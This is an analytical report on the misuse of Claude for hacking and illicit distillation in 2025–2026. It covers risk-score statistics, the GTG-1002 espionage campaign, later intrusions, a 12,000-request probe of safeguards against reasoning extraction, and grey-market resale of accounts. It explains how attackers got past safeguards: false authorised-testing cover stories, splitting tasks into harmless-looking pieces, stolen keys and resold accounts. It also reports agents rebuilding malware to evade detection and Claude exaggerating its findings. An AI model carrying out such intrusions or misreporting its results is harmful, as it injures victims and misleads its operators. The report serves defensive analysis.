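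The number of techniques an account used predicted its risk score no better, with a correlation of r = 0.27. The typical account used 16 techniques, a range that the researchers say might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago. The November 2025 espionage campaign, which had a risk score of 100, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the most skilled attackers averaged about 20 techniques, not many more than the least skilled, who averaged about 16.

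The choice of interface mattered even less. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them. The risk score gives extra points for using such tools, yet people who used only the chat window had much the same scores as people who used only coding tools.

The obvious explanation is that Claude supplies the skill. An attacker who once had to know how to write malware can now ask for it, so what attackers know beforehand matters less than what they try to do. Anthropic reached a similar view in September 2026 after investigating individual hacking operations and finding that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it. But the same company selected and investigated those cases, so they add only modest support.

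The true correlation may be stronger than 0.28, because Claude can grade only the skill that shows in a conversation. An expert who types short, lazy requests may look like a beginner, and such errors pull a correlation towards zero. If half the variation in the skill grades were random error, the true correlation would be about 0.4, which is still far from a close relationship.

Selection could also make skill seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general. If Anthropic notices an account only when its owner is plainly skilled or its activity is plainly harmful, unskilled people who do nothing very harmful would never enter the data, and the unskilled people who remain would all be harmful. But the remaining score still gives points for avoiding detection, which skilled attackers presumably do better, and that would make skill seem to matter more than it does.

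Guru and colleagues also removed skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed, so the skill grade did not create the group of high scorers. But this is weak evidence about skill in the world, because skill is only one of several things within a part worth 35 points, and removing a small part of a total usually has little effect on the ranking.

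The finding suggests that unskilled attackers can do a lot of damage, so developers shouldn't concentrate only on experts, and a safeguard that stops unskilled people deals with more than a minor part of the problem. In hacking, at least, it seems better to define the attackers a safeguard should stop by what they try to do with the model than by their skill. Anthropic's classifiers already sort requests this way, and they block some activities outright, such as developing ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) or stealing data in bulk. Riskier work that defenders also do goes through a verification programme, a form of trusted access.

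However, Claude graded skill at hacking, including how much expertise the work needs and whether the attacker's tools are custom-made or off the shelf. It did not grade skill at jailbreaking, so the correlation of 0.28 does not help decide how good a jailbreaker a classifier must withstand.

### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations with less effort, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

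An invented example shows how much of an effect improved detection could have by itself. Suppose 1,000 minor attackers and 500 serious ones misuse a model every half-year, and nothing about them changes. At first the developer catches 20% of each group. Its detection then improves, but only for the serious attackers.

| Share of serious attackers caught | Minor attackers caught | Serious attackers caught | Serious share of all those caught |
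|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (first half-year) | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| 30% (second half-year, small improvement) | 200 | 150 | 43% |
| 50% (second half-year, large improvement) | 200 | 250 | 56% |

The last row closely matches the rise that Anthropic reported, even though the attackers are the same as before. But better detection would explain the whole rise only if the developer became about two and a half times as good at catching serious attackers, relative to minor ones, within a year, which is a big improvement. Becoming one and a half times as good would explain less than half of the rise.

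Anthropic changed its enforcement during the study. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was introducing "probes", which monitor Claude's internal activity as it writes and flag possible misuse, and was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. These changes came near the end of the second half-year, so they probably can't account for most of the rise. Wider enforcement can also hide a real increase in danger if it catches many more minor offenders, because the serious share then falls.

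The study included only cases recorded in enough detail. If investigators began writing fuller accounts of serious cases, more of those cases would have qualified, even if the number Anthropic caught stayed the same.

The researchers point to changes in what people used Claude for. Searching a victim's network for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while developing attack capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are consistent with attackers using AI later in their operations, but also with Anthropic getting better at spotting work inside networks, so they don't show which explanation is right.

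Techniques also changed little compared with the jump in risk. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. One possible explanation is that many accounts scored close to the line between low and medium risk. If scores follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of them within ten points of the average, then an average only six points higher on the 100-point scale would increase the share above the line 1.7-fold, from 33.5% to 56.1%.

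Claude also improved over the year. Part of the score depends on what the model can enable, so the same attacker with the same plan could score higher by using a newer model. That would be a real increase in danger and would call for stronger safeguards on each new model, but it would not be evidence that more capable attackers had arrived.

Guru and colleagues also state that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. Their evidence is the rising share of riskier accounts, but a share can rise while the total falls. A better test of both claims would be to run the newest detection tools on conversations from the first six months, if Anthropic still has them, and count the serious cases Anthropic missed at the time. Until someone does that, a rise seems plausible, but its reported size seems unreliable.

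### Verizon's reading of the same data

The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security breaches. Anthropic supplied the first eleven months of its data, covering 793 accounts, for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon could compare those accounts with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches reported by nearly a hundred contributors, data that Anthropic doesn't have.

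Verizon's conclusions are less alarming. It notes that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts were rated high or critical, which means seven at most. Nearly all of the rise Anthropic described must therefore be in accounts rated medium, unless the last month was very unusual or Anthropic changed its ratings between the two publications.

Verizon also measured how unusual the attackers' techniques were by counting the known hacking tools and malicious programs that use each one. The median count was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So attackers mostly asked Claude for help with things that plenty of software already does, and Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up familiar methods. This supports OpenAI's October 2025 finding with data from another company.

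However, the measure could not identify a completely new method as new, because everything in the data had to match an entry in MITRE's catalogue. Verizon openly acknowledges this. Guru and colleagues also complain that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent carrying out a whole chain of steps and deciding for itself what to do next. They think this ability most distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. Counting separate techniques would miss it, even if every step were decades old.

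Verizon's most useful addition is a comparison with real breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for which attackers sought AI help in getting into a system, but its share of actual break-ins has barely moved in recent years and stands at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. It may give inexperienced groups better English without getting them many more victims. The number of phishing break-ins could still have risen if other kinds grew equally fast. Verizon's data also leaves out fraud against individuals, where fluent writing may help more.

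The exploitation of software flaws is more worrying. It accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and it has become the most common way into a victim's network, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% the previous year according to Mishcon de Reya. Verizon does not show that AI caused the increase. Its breach data runs from October 2024 to November 2025, which overlaps with Anthropic's data on the banned accounts for only nine months, and no evidence links particular accounts to particular break-ins.

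Verizon says defenders need to keep up with faster attacks but don't need to reinvent their defences. AI developers' classifiers can recognise familiar techniques more easily than new ones, though security staff also use many of the familiar ones. Verizon also warned that its assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published. The 832 accounts used models generally available up to March 2026, and Anthropic has since released considerably more capable ones.

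## Intrusions run through Claude, November 2025 to August 2026

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which Claude carried out much of the attack, one by an extortionist and one by a state espionage group. Anthropic described several more in September 2026. Unlike the scores for the 832 banned accounts, these cases show how many people each attack required, how far it got and which safeguards failed to stop it.

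### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude looked for weak points, helped with the break-ins and sorted the stolen data. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more. Anthropic gives no figure for what the victims paid.

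The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing and a detailed account of preferred methods. Claude made many of the decisions within those limits, including how to get into a network and which data to take. Anthropic concluded that one person could now have the impact of a whole criminal team, and that an attack's complexity no longer indicates the attacker's skill. The instruction file supports the first conclusion better than the second, because someone who can write down a working method for breaking into company networks is not a beginner.

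### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, the group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which VentureBeat puts at four.

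The group had built software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and ranked the stolen data by its intelligence value. At its busiest, it made several requests a second.

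People picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or deciding which data to keep. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

That estimate doesn't include building the software. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did this and that it was the hardest part of the system. Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without the system, but didn't consider it fully automatic. Claude also exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had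 to check its results.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described Anthropic's response to the campaign to Congress in December 2025. The company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity and banned the accounts over the next ten days, according to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The attackers had used many accounts and hidden their traffic behind a network they controlled.

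Claude's refusal training failed against a false cover story, and a classifier judging one small job at a time would have had little evidence of misuse. Anthropic caught the group because the activity went on for so long. But two weeks was enough time for several break-ins, and banning a Claude account does not remove a spy who is already inside a victim's network. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

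### What outside researchers doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November report, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that let other defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. A specialist known as djnn, quoted by The Stack, objected that hardly any of the information could be verified. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one from a month earlier, in which the security firm Volexity described a suspected Chinese group using language models and published its technical evidence.

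Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. These are questions about uplift, and Anthropic's report doesn't include enough information to answer them. The attackers mostly used free, widely available hacking tools, and Anthropic did not compare the campaign with what the same people could have done using those tools and ordinary automation.

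Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have a policy interest in the case, though not the one LeCun alleged. In his testimony, Graham used the case to argue for keeping American export controls on AI chips. That interest is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's account was wrong.

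Some critics also wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that Claude was good at coding and working independently and no Chinese model matched it. The group also tried hard to hide its traffic, which seems odd if it wanted to be seen.

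Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company, but did not want to publish them. MITRE ATT&CK has since listed the campaign, attributing it to an actor with a "likely China nexus". The entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it adds little independent confirmation. Still, the critics mostly disputed how much the AI had contributed and how much of the account they could check. The most important claim for safeguards is that a cover story and small tasks were enough to get past them. Anthropic had little reason to invent this claim, since it admits a failure.

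Anthropic's September 2026 report addressed some of the criticism. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the report includes indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it, but that it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. In July, two months before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft had described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests, so part of that case also has outside support.

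### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the methods of GTG-1002 would spread. By September 2026 it had found them in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One reason is that anyone can now download software that directs AI agents through an attack, which lets attackers skip much of the work that Klein called the hardest. Several of the groups used or adapted such software.

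| Attacker | Skill and resources | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | State-linked, with its own malware and phishing system | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group | Several operators, two of them computing undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data, citizen records and access to a retailer's live systems |
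| ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminals with separate tools, some using stolen AI access | No total given | Over a terabyte from one company; data on about 200 customers of another |
| French-speaking hacktivist | One person using stolen AI access | 42 organisations | Access to at least 14; an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |

The Russian group's behaviour matches that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Most of its targets were connected to Ukraine or to military drones, and it copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now,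 "at least in theory", rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond.

Press coverage made the Chinese-speaking group look more amateur than Anthropic did. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) refers at one point to two undergraduates running an automated search for software flaws. Anthropic describes a larger team that included two undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. One of the team's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. Some may not be real, since Claude's output in 2025 included exaggerated results, but the team's own lab tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

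The cases linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, stand out for their speed. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They were not especially careful, and one left passwords and a server address exposed.

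The hacktivist attacked European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including users' political opinions, then built a site where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement. The whole operation lasted a month and relied on stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude at the customer's expense. Criminals also resell stolen keys. Requests made with a stolen key are mixed in with the legitimate customer's, which makes it harder to ban only the attacker.

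The hacktivist broke into at least a third of the targets. The Chinese state group had broken into about one in eight of its own, if VentureBeat's count is right. These rates are a poor comparison of skill, because a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company, and Claude had improved in the meantime. But the hacktivist's success shows that safeguards designed only for state teams could miss a lone attacker who causes serious harm.

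### Whether attackers still need skill

"Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," Anthropic wrote in September 2026. This could mean that an attack needs fewer people or that attackers need to know less, and the evidence for these two claims is quite different.

The cases support the first meaning well. A single hacktivist pursued 42 targets and wrote a search engine for the stolen data, and in the 2025 espionage campaign one operator supervised what Graham estimated to be ten people's work. In both cases the attackers needed far less labour than before.

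However, none of the four attackers is clearly a beginner. The Russian operator appears to belong to one of the world's most experienced espionage services. The Chinese-speaking team included someone with training in the security industry, and Anthropic describes several of the opportunistic criminals as "advanced threat actors". Even the hacktivist knew enough to write a custom tool for finding exposed keys, or at least to see that one would be useful.

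That last qualification weakens the objection. Claude may have written much of the custom software, so its quality is no longer good evidence of what its owner knew. Anthropic also found that some operators set only a general goal and may not have understood the systems they had broken into. Its August 2025 report has more direct evidence about beginners, including people with few technical skills who used Claude to develop ransomware. Together with the weak link between skill and risk among the 832 banned accounts, this suggests that attackers probably need less knowledge than they used to. But the published cases don't include a true novice running a campaign on the scale of these four.

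The attacks were also less sophisticated than Anthropic's headline suggests. Most relied on stolen passwords, exposed services, phishing and software that the victim had not updated, and Anthropic says that none needed an entirely new technique. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", close to OpenAI's view that attackers use AI to do familiar things faster. That summary omits that the hacktivist got into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw, and that the Chinese-speaking team was continuously finding new flaws. Installing every available update would not have protected a victim from those flaws.

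### More capable attackers or a stronger strongest attacker

AI could enable more people to carry out a serious attack, or it could make the most capable attackers more capable. Developers would need to respond differently to each.

Suppose a safeguard stops each capable attacker 99% of the time, independently of the others. With 10 attackers, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. With 300, the chance is about 95%. If the 300 are no more skilled than the 10, designers can keep assuming the same level of skill, but the safeguard would have to stop each attacker about 99.97% of the time to bring the overall risk back to 10%. Monitoring would have to change as well, because a team that can spend ten days mapping one campaign can't do so for hundreds at once.

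Attackers may also become more persistent. Anthropic points out that automation makes attacks cheaper while leaving the possible payoff about the same, so targets that were once not worth the trouble become worthwhile. A criminal who gives up when a scheme stops paying will therefore give up later, even without learning anything new. Safeguards designed around how persistent attackers are need to allow for this.

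If the strongest attacker improves, the 99% figure may no longer hold, and making the same safeguard more consistent won't help much. The developer would need to design for a more skilled attacker and would probably need a different kind of safeguard, such as restricting a capability to vetted users.

The 2026 cases support the claim that capable attackers are becoming more numerous better than the claim that strong attackers are improving. They show small groups and individuals doing what used to take larger teams. But Anthropic doesn't compare the Russian group's results with what Midnight Blizzard achieved before it had Claude. The automatic rebuilding of malware and the steady search for new flaws could well be signs that strong attackers are improving, but a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

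No published count supports even the increase in the number of capable attackers, and a handful of notable cases cannot show whether there are now twice as many or twenty times as many.

### No cyber misuse found on Fable or Mythos

All the cyber cases in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and the only misuse it reported on them was one case of illicit distillation. If these models are much more useful to hackers, hackers would probably want them.

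Anthropic credits its safeguards, which it says greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. But if the safeguards had blocked attackers, the failed attempts would themselves be malicious activity. Either few attackers tried these models, perhaps because they expected to fail, or Anthropic doesn't count blocked requests as activity. It has not published how many cyber requests it blocked on these models, which would help settle the question.

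It is at least as plausible that attackers used less guarded models instead of Fable. The attackers in these cases were doing well with older Claude models, so they had little reason to try to get past Fable's safeguards. After someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software flaws. The test covered only the flaws in that one report, and the models might perform differently on harder tasks. But most of the 2026 intrusions started from stolen credentials or known weaknesses, for which a less guarded model was good enough.

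There was also less time for misuse to happen and become known. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, but Mythos Preview did not appear until April, and then only as a limited release. The suspension in June interrupted access to Fable 5. Investigations also take time. For example, two months passed between the detection of GTG-1002 and its publication.

The absence of published cases involving Fable and Mythos might mean little. Anthropic describes about six groups in the cyber part of its report. If the two models had accounted for a tenth of the opportunities for misuse, and attackers had been as likely to misuse them as any other model, there would be about a 53% chance that none of the six cases involved them. The tenth is an invented figure. Anthropic's statement about cyber activity seems to cover more than the published cases, which would make it stronger evidence, but outsiders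 can't tell how much stronger without knowing how many cases Anthropic investigated in total.

Restricted access is the safeguard with the most direct evidence, because Anthropic caught someone trying to get around it. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. The actor then stole access keys for several providers' models from one AI vendor and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was a pre-release Claude model. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all of them failed, according to Anthropic.

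At least one capable criminal wanted a stronger model and could not get it, which counts against displacement explaining everything. Access controls kept this person from making any requests to the model, whereas a developer relying on a classifier alone would have had to stop them on every request.

Those controls did not keep everyone out. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg's source showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that the group succeeded partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that they still had access when the story came out later in April. The contractor's access was a bigger weakness in the barriers around Mythos than anything GTG-50020 could find in thirty companies. Anthropic said it was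 investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

The forum members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so their case doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, but it does make the finding less reassuring. The group used Mythos regularly for some time, and nothing in Anthropic's public statement suggests that the company had noticed before Bloomberg asked about it. A state team with the same access would have had strong reason to keep its requests small and ordinary, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic may therefore have missed some misuse, and it is more likely to have missed a few careful users than campaigns like the noisy, high-volume ones it caught on its other models.

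Restricted access and displacement probably explain most of the absence, and the short exposure makes it less surprising. Safeguards may have contributed a great deal by making Fable unattractive to criminals who could use something else. If so, a developer could infer from the absence that the safeguards changed where attackers went, but not how long they would hold against someone who needed Fable and kept trying.

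## Mass copying of model outputs and resale of access

Most of the hackers who misused Claude wanted data from a few dozen victims. But a company that wants to copy Claude needs millions of its answers, and has a reason to keep collecting them as long as Claude is better than its own model. The companies accused of doing this are among the most persistent attackers on record. They also rely on resold accounts, which anyone with a little money can buy.

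### Why copying draws patient attackers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when a company does it covertly to someone else's model, against the provider's terms. The student's makers need a large collection of good questions and answers, preferably with the reasoning the teacher wrote out before each answer, but they don't need access to the teacher's internals. Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of their models' reasoning, partly to make copying harder.

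Mass copying of model outputs is attractive to an organisation with money and time because developing the same abilities independently would take far more of both. Even partial success is useful, since every answer has some value as training data and the organisation keeps what it collected before a ban. It also helps that the people doing the copying are often AI engineers, who have a good idea of how the safeguards are likely to work.

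### The disclosures from 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that disguised where the requests came from, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect the models' answers automatically.

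Google disclosed its own cases the same month. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's full reasoning. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, SecurityBrief Asia reported. According to Joyce, the attempts Google had stopped came from researchers and companies around the world, so this isn't only a Chinese practice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), also from February, reported the largest numbers. It accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

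By September Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, over different periods.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
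| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If these attributions are right, DeepSeek collected more on an average day in July than in the whole campaign Anthropic exposed in February, so being caught and publicly named evidently didn't stop it.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

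Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) described an earlier count of the same campaign. In a letter of June 10, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those fell in May and early June, about 122 million of the 151 million must have come in the following eight weeks, at about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace or Anthropic later recognised a lot of traffic that it had missed. In the second case, its detection rate for the biggest campaign it knew of would have been quite low.

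Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, as an ordinary customer might, and a per-account usage limit would have blocked few of them.

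### What the accused companies have answered

All these attributions are Anthropic's, and outsiders can't check them. In February Anthropic said it had relied on internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is more specific than the evidence in most threat reports. But some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so knowing who controls an account doesn't show who is using it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep American export controls on chips.

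The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It also had not answered the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

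China's government replied after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Its Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The claim about American companies may be true, but it doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts, which distinguishes these campaigns from ordinary distillation.

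### Twelve thousand test requests

One of these campaigns is the best-documented case so far of an attacker systematically testing a safeguard. A company that Anthropic doesn't name sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to extract its reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the attacker then used those techniques in a larger campaign.

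Anthropic doesn't say how many of the techniques worked, but a very small share would have been enough. If the safeguards had stopped 99.9% of them, red-teamers would probably have rated the safeguards excellent, and the company would still have found about a dozen techniques that worked. To have an even chance of stopping all 12,000, the safeguards would have needed to stop each one about 99.994% of the time. This assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently. Variations on one idea tend to fail together, so the real requirement is probably less extreme. The test was also small by these attackers' standards, since 12,000 requests take about six minutes at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign.

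People who design safeguards for the worst case have always assumed that someone would do this, and now there is an example. The company needed only accounts and patience, not a leaked design, an inside source or an understanding of why a technique worked. A low average success rate across many techniques can falsely reassure people testing a safeguard, because the attacker will reuse only the few that work best.

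Such a test also helps the developer, because thousands of odd requests aimed at one safeguard are easy to notice, and blocking the sender then would prevent the later campaign. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the test before or after the larger attack began. That detail would help readers a lot in judging how well its monitoring works against adaptive attackers.

This case also may not generalize well to weapons. The company could see immediately whether a technique had worked, because the answer either contained Claude's reasoning or didn't. A novice asking about a pathogen can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so they would learn much less from sending 12,000 variations.

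### Resold accounts and stolen keys

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but many people there want it. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* found academics and engineers who preferred it to Chinese models for writing code. A large grey market serves them. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) describes businesses known as "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests to Claude through accounts the businesses control. Other specialists supply the accounts, phone numbers and payment methods, and some recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Because hardly anyone runs the whole chain, the suppliers and customers remain when a developer shuts down one operator, and a replacement can be running within hours.

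Prices are usually 70 to 90% below Anthropic's. Operators keep them low partly by splitting subscriptions among many customers and collecting free trial credit, and partly by using accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how large a share those make up. Customers' conversations are another source of income, because they pass through the operator's server and make good training data. In May Qian could not verify that operators were systematically selling them. In September Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought such records, and that MiniMax had secretly set up a resale business offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' conversations. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, accordingly treats distillation as an offshoot of the grey market, and expects government action against distillation to have limited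 effect because that market is so profitable.

Some of the resold access comes from stolen keys. Criminals also use stolen keys themselves, as the hacktivist did against European political parties. In one of the cases linked to ShinyHunters, an attacker stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Resellers help unskilled attackers evade detection and bans. They disguise the buyer's location and replace banned accounts, so the buyer doesn't need to know how to do either, just as someone who buys a jailbroken chatbot doesn't need to do the jailbreaking. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Some of the biology researchers Anthropic investigated were also customers of resellers.

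The market also undermines the basic assumption of account monitoring that each account belongs to one user. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One attacker may spread questions over hundreds of accounts, and a single account may contain questions from a dozen strangers. Guru and colleagues' count of 832 attackers could therefore be too high or too low.

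Some of the people behind the requests may not know they are using Claude. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about one person to what the customer thought was Kimi. Anthropic received this as a request to Claude, but a developer would be wrong to count it as an attacker choosing Claude.

But buyers also take risks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of them. The team tested three services in depth, and 11 of the 24 models on offer failed a check of whether they were what the seller claimed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The tests didn't include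 Claude, so the rates may differ for it. Still, someone who buys access to a leading model to get dangerous biological knowledge might receive a weaker model's confident mistakes, and would be giving every question to a stranger who may keep and sell it.

### From commercial gain to mass harm

Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly reach a model by the same route as a programmer in Shanghai. This seems right as far as access goes. Designers of location blocks, bans and identity checks should assume that even a novice can hire professional help to get around them, because such help is already sold for less than the official product.

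Persistence is harder to generalize to other attackers, because it depends on what the attacker gains and risks by trying again. A company that loses an account loses a few dollars and some time, while someone planning mass murder risks prison with every suspicious request and gains nothing from a partial answer. The attacker may also need far fewer answers. An account in Alibaba's campaign made about 860 exchanges a day at the peak, so a ban after one day left Alibaba with a tiny fraction of what it wanted. Someone who needs fifty answers about a weapon could get them all in a morning, unless a safeguard blocks the answers themselves. Methods that detect distillers by their volume of requests would probably miss this person.

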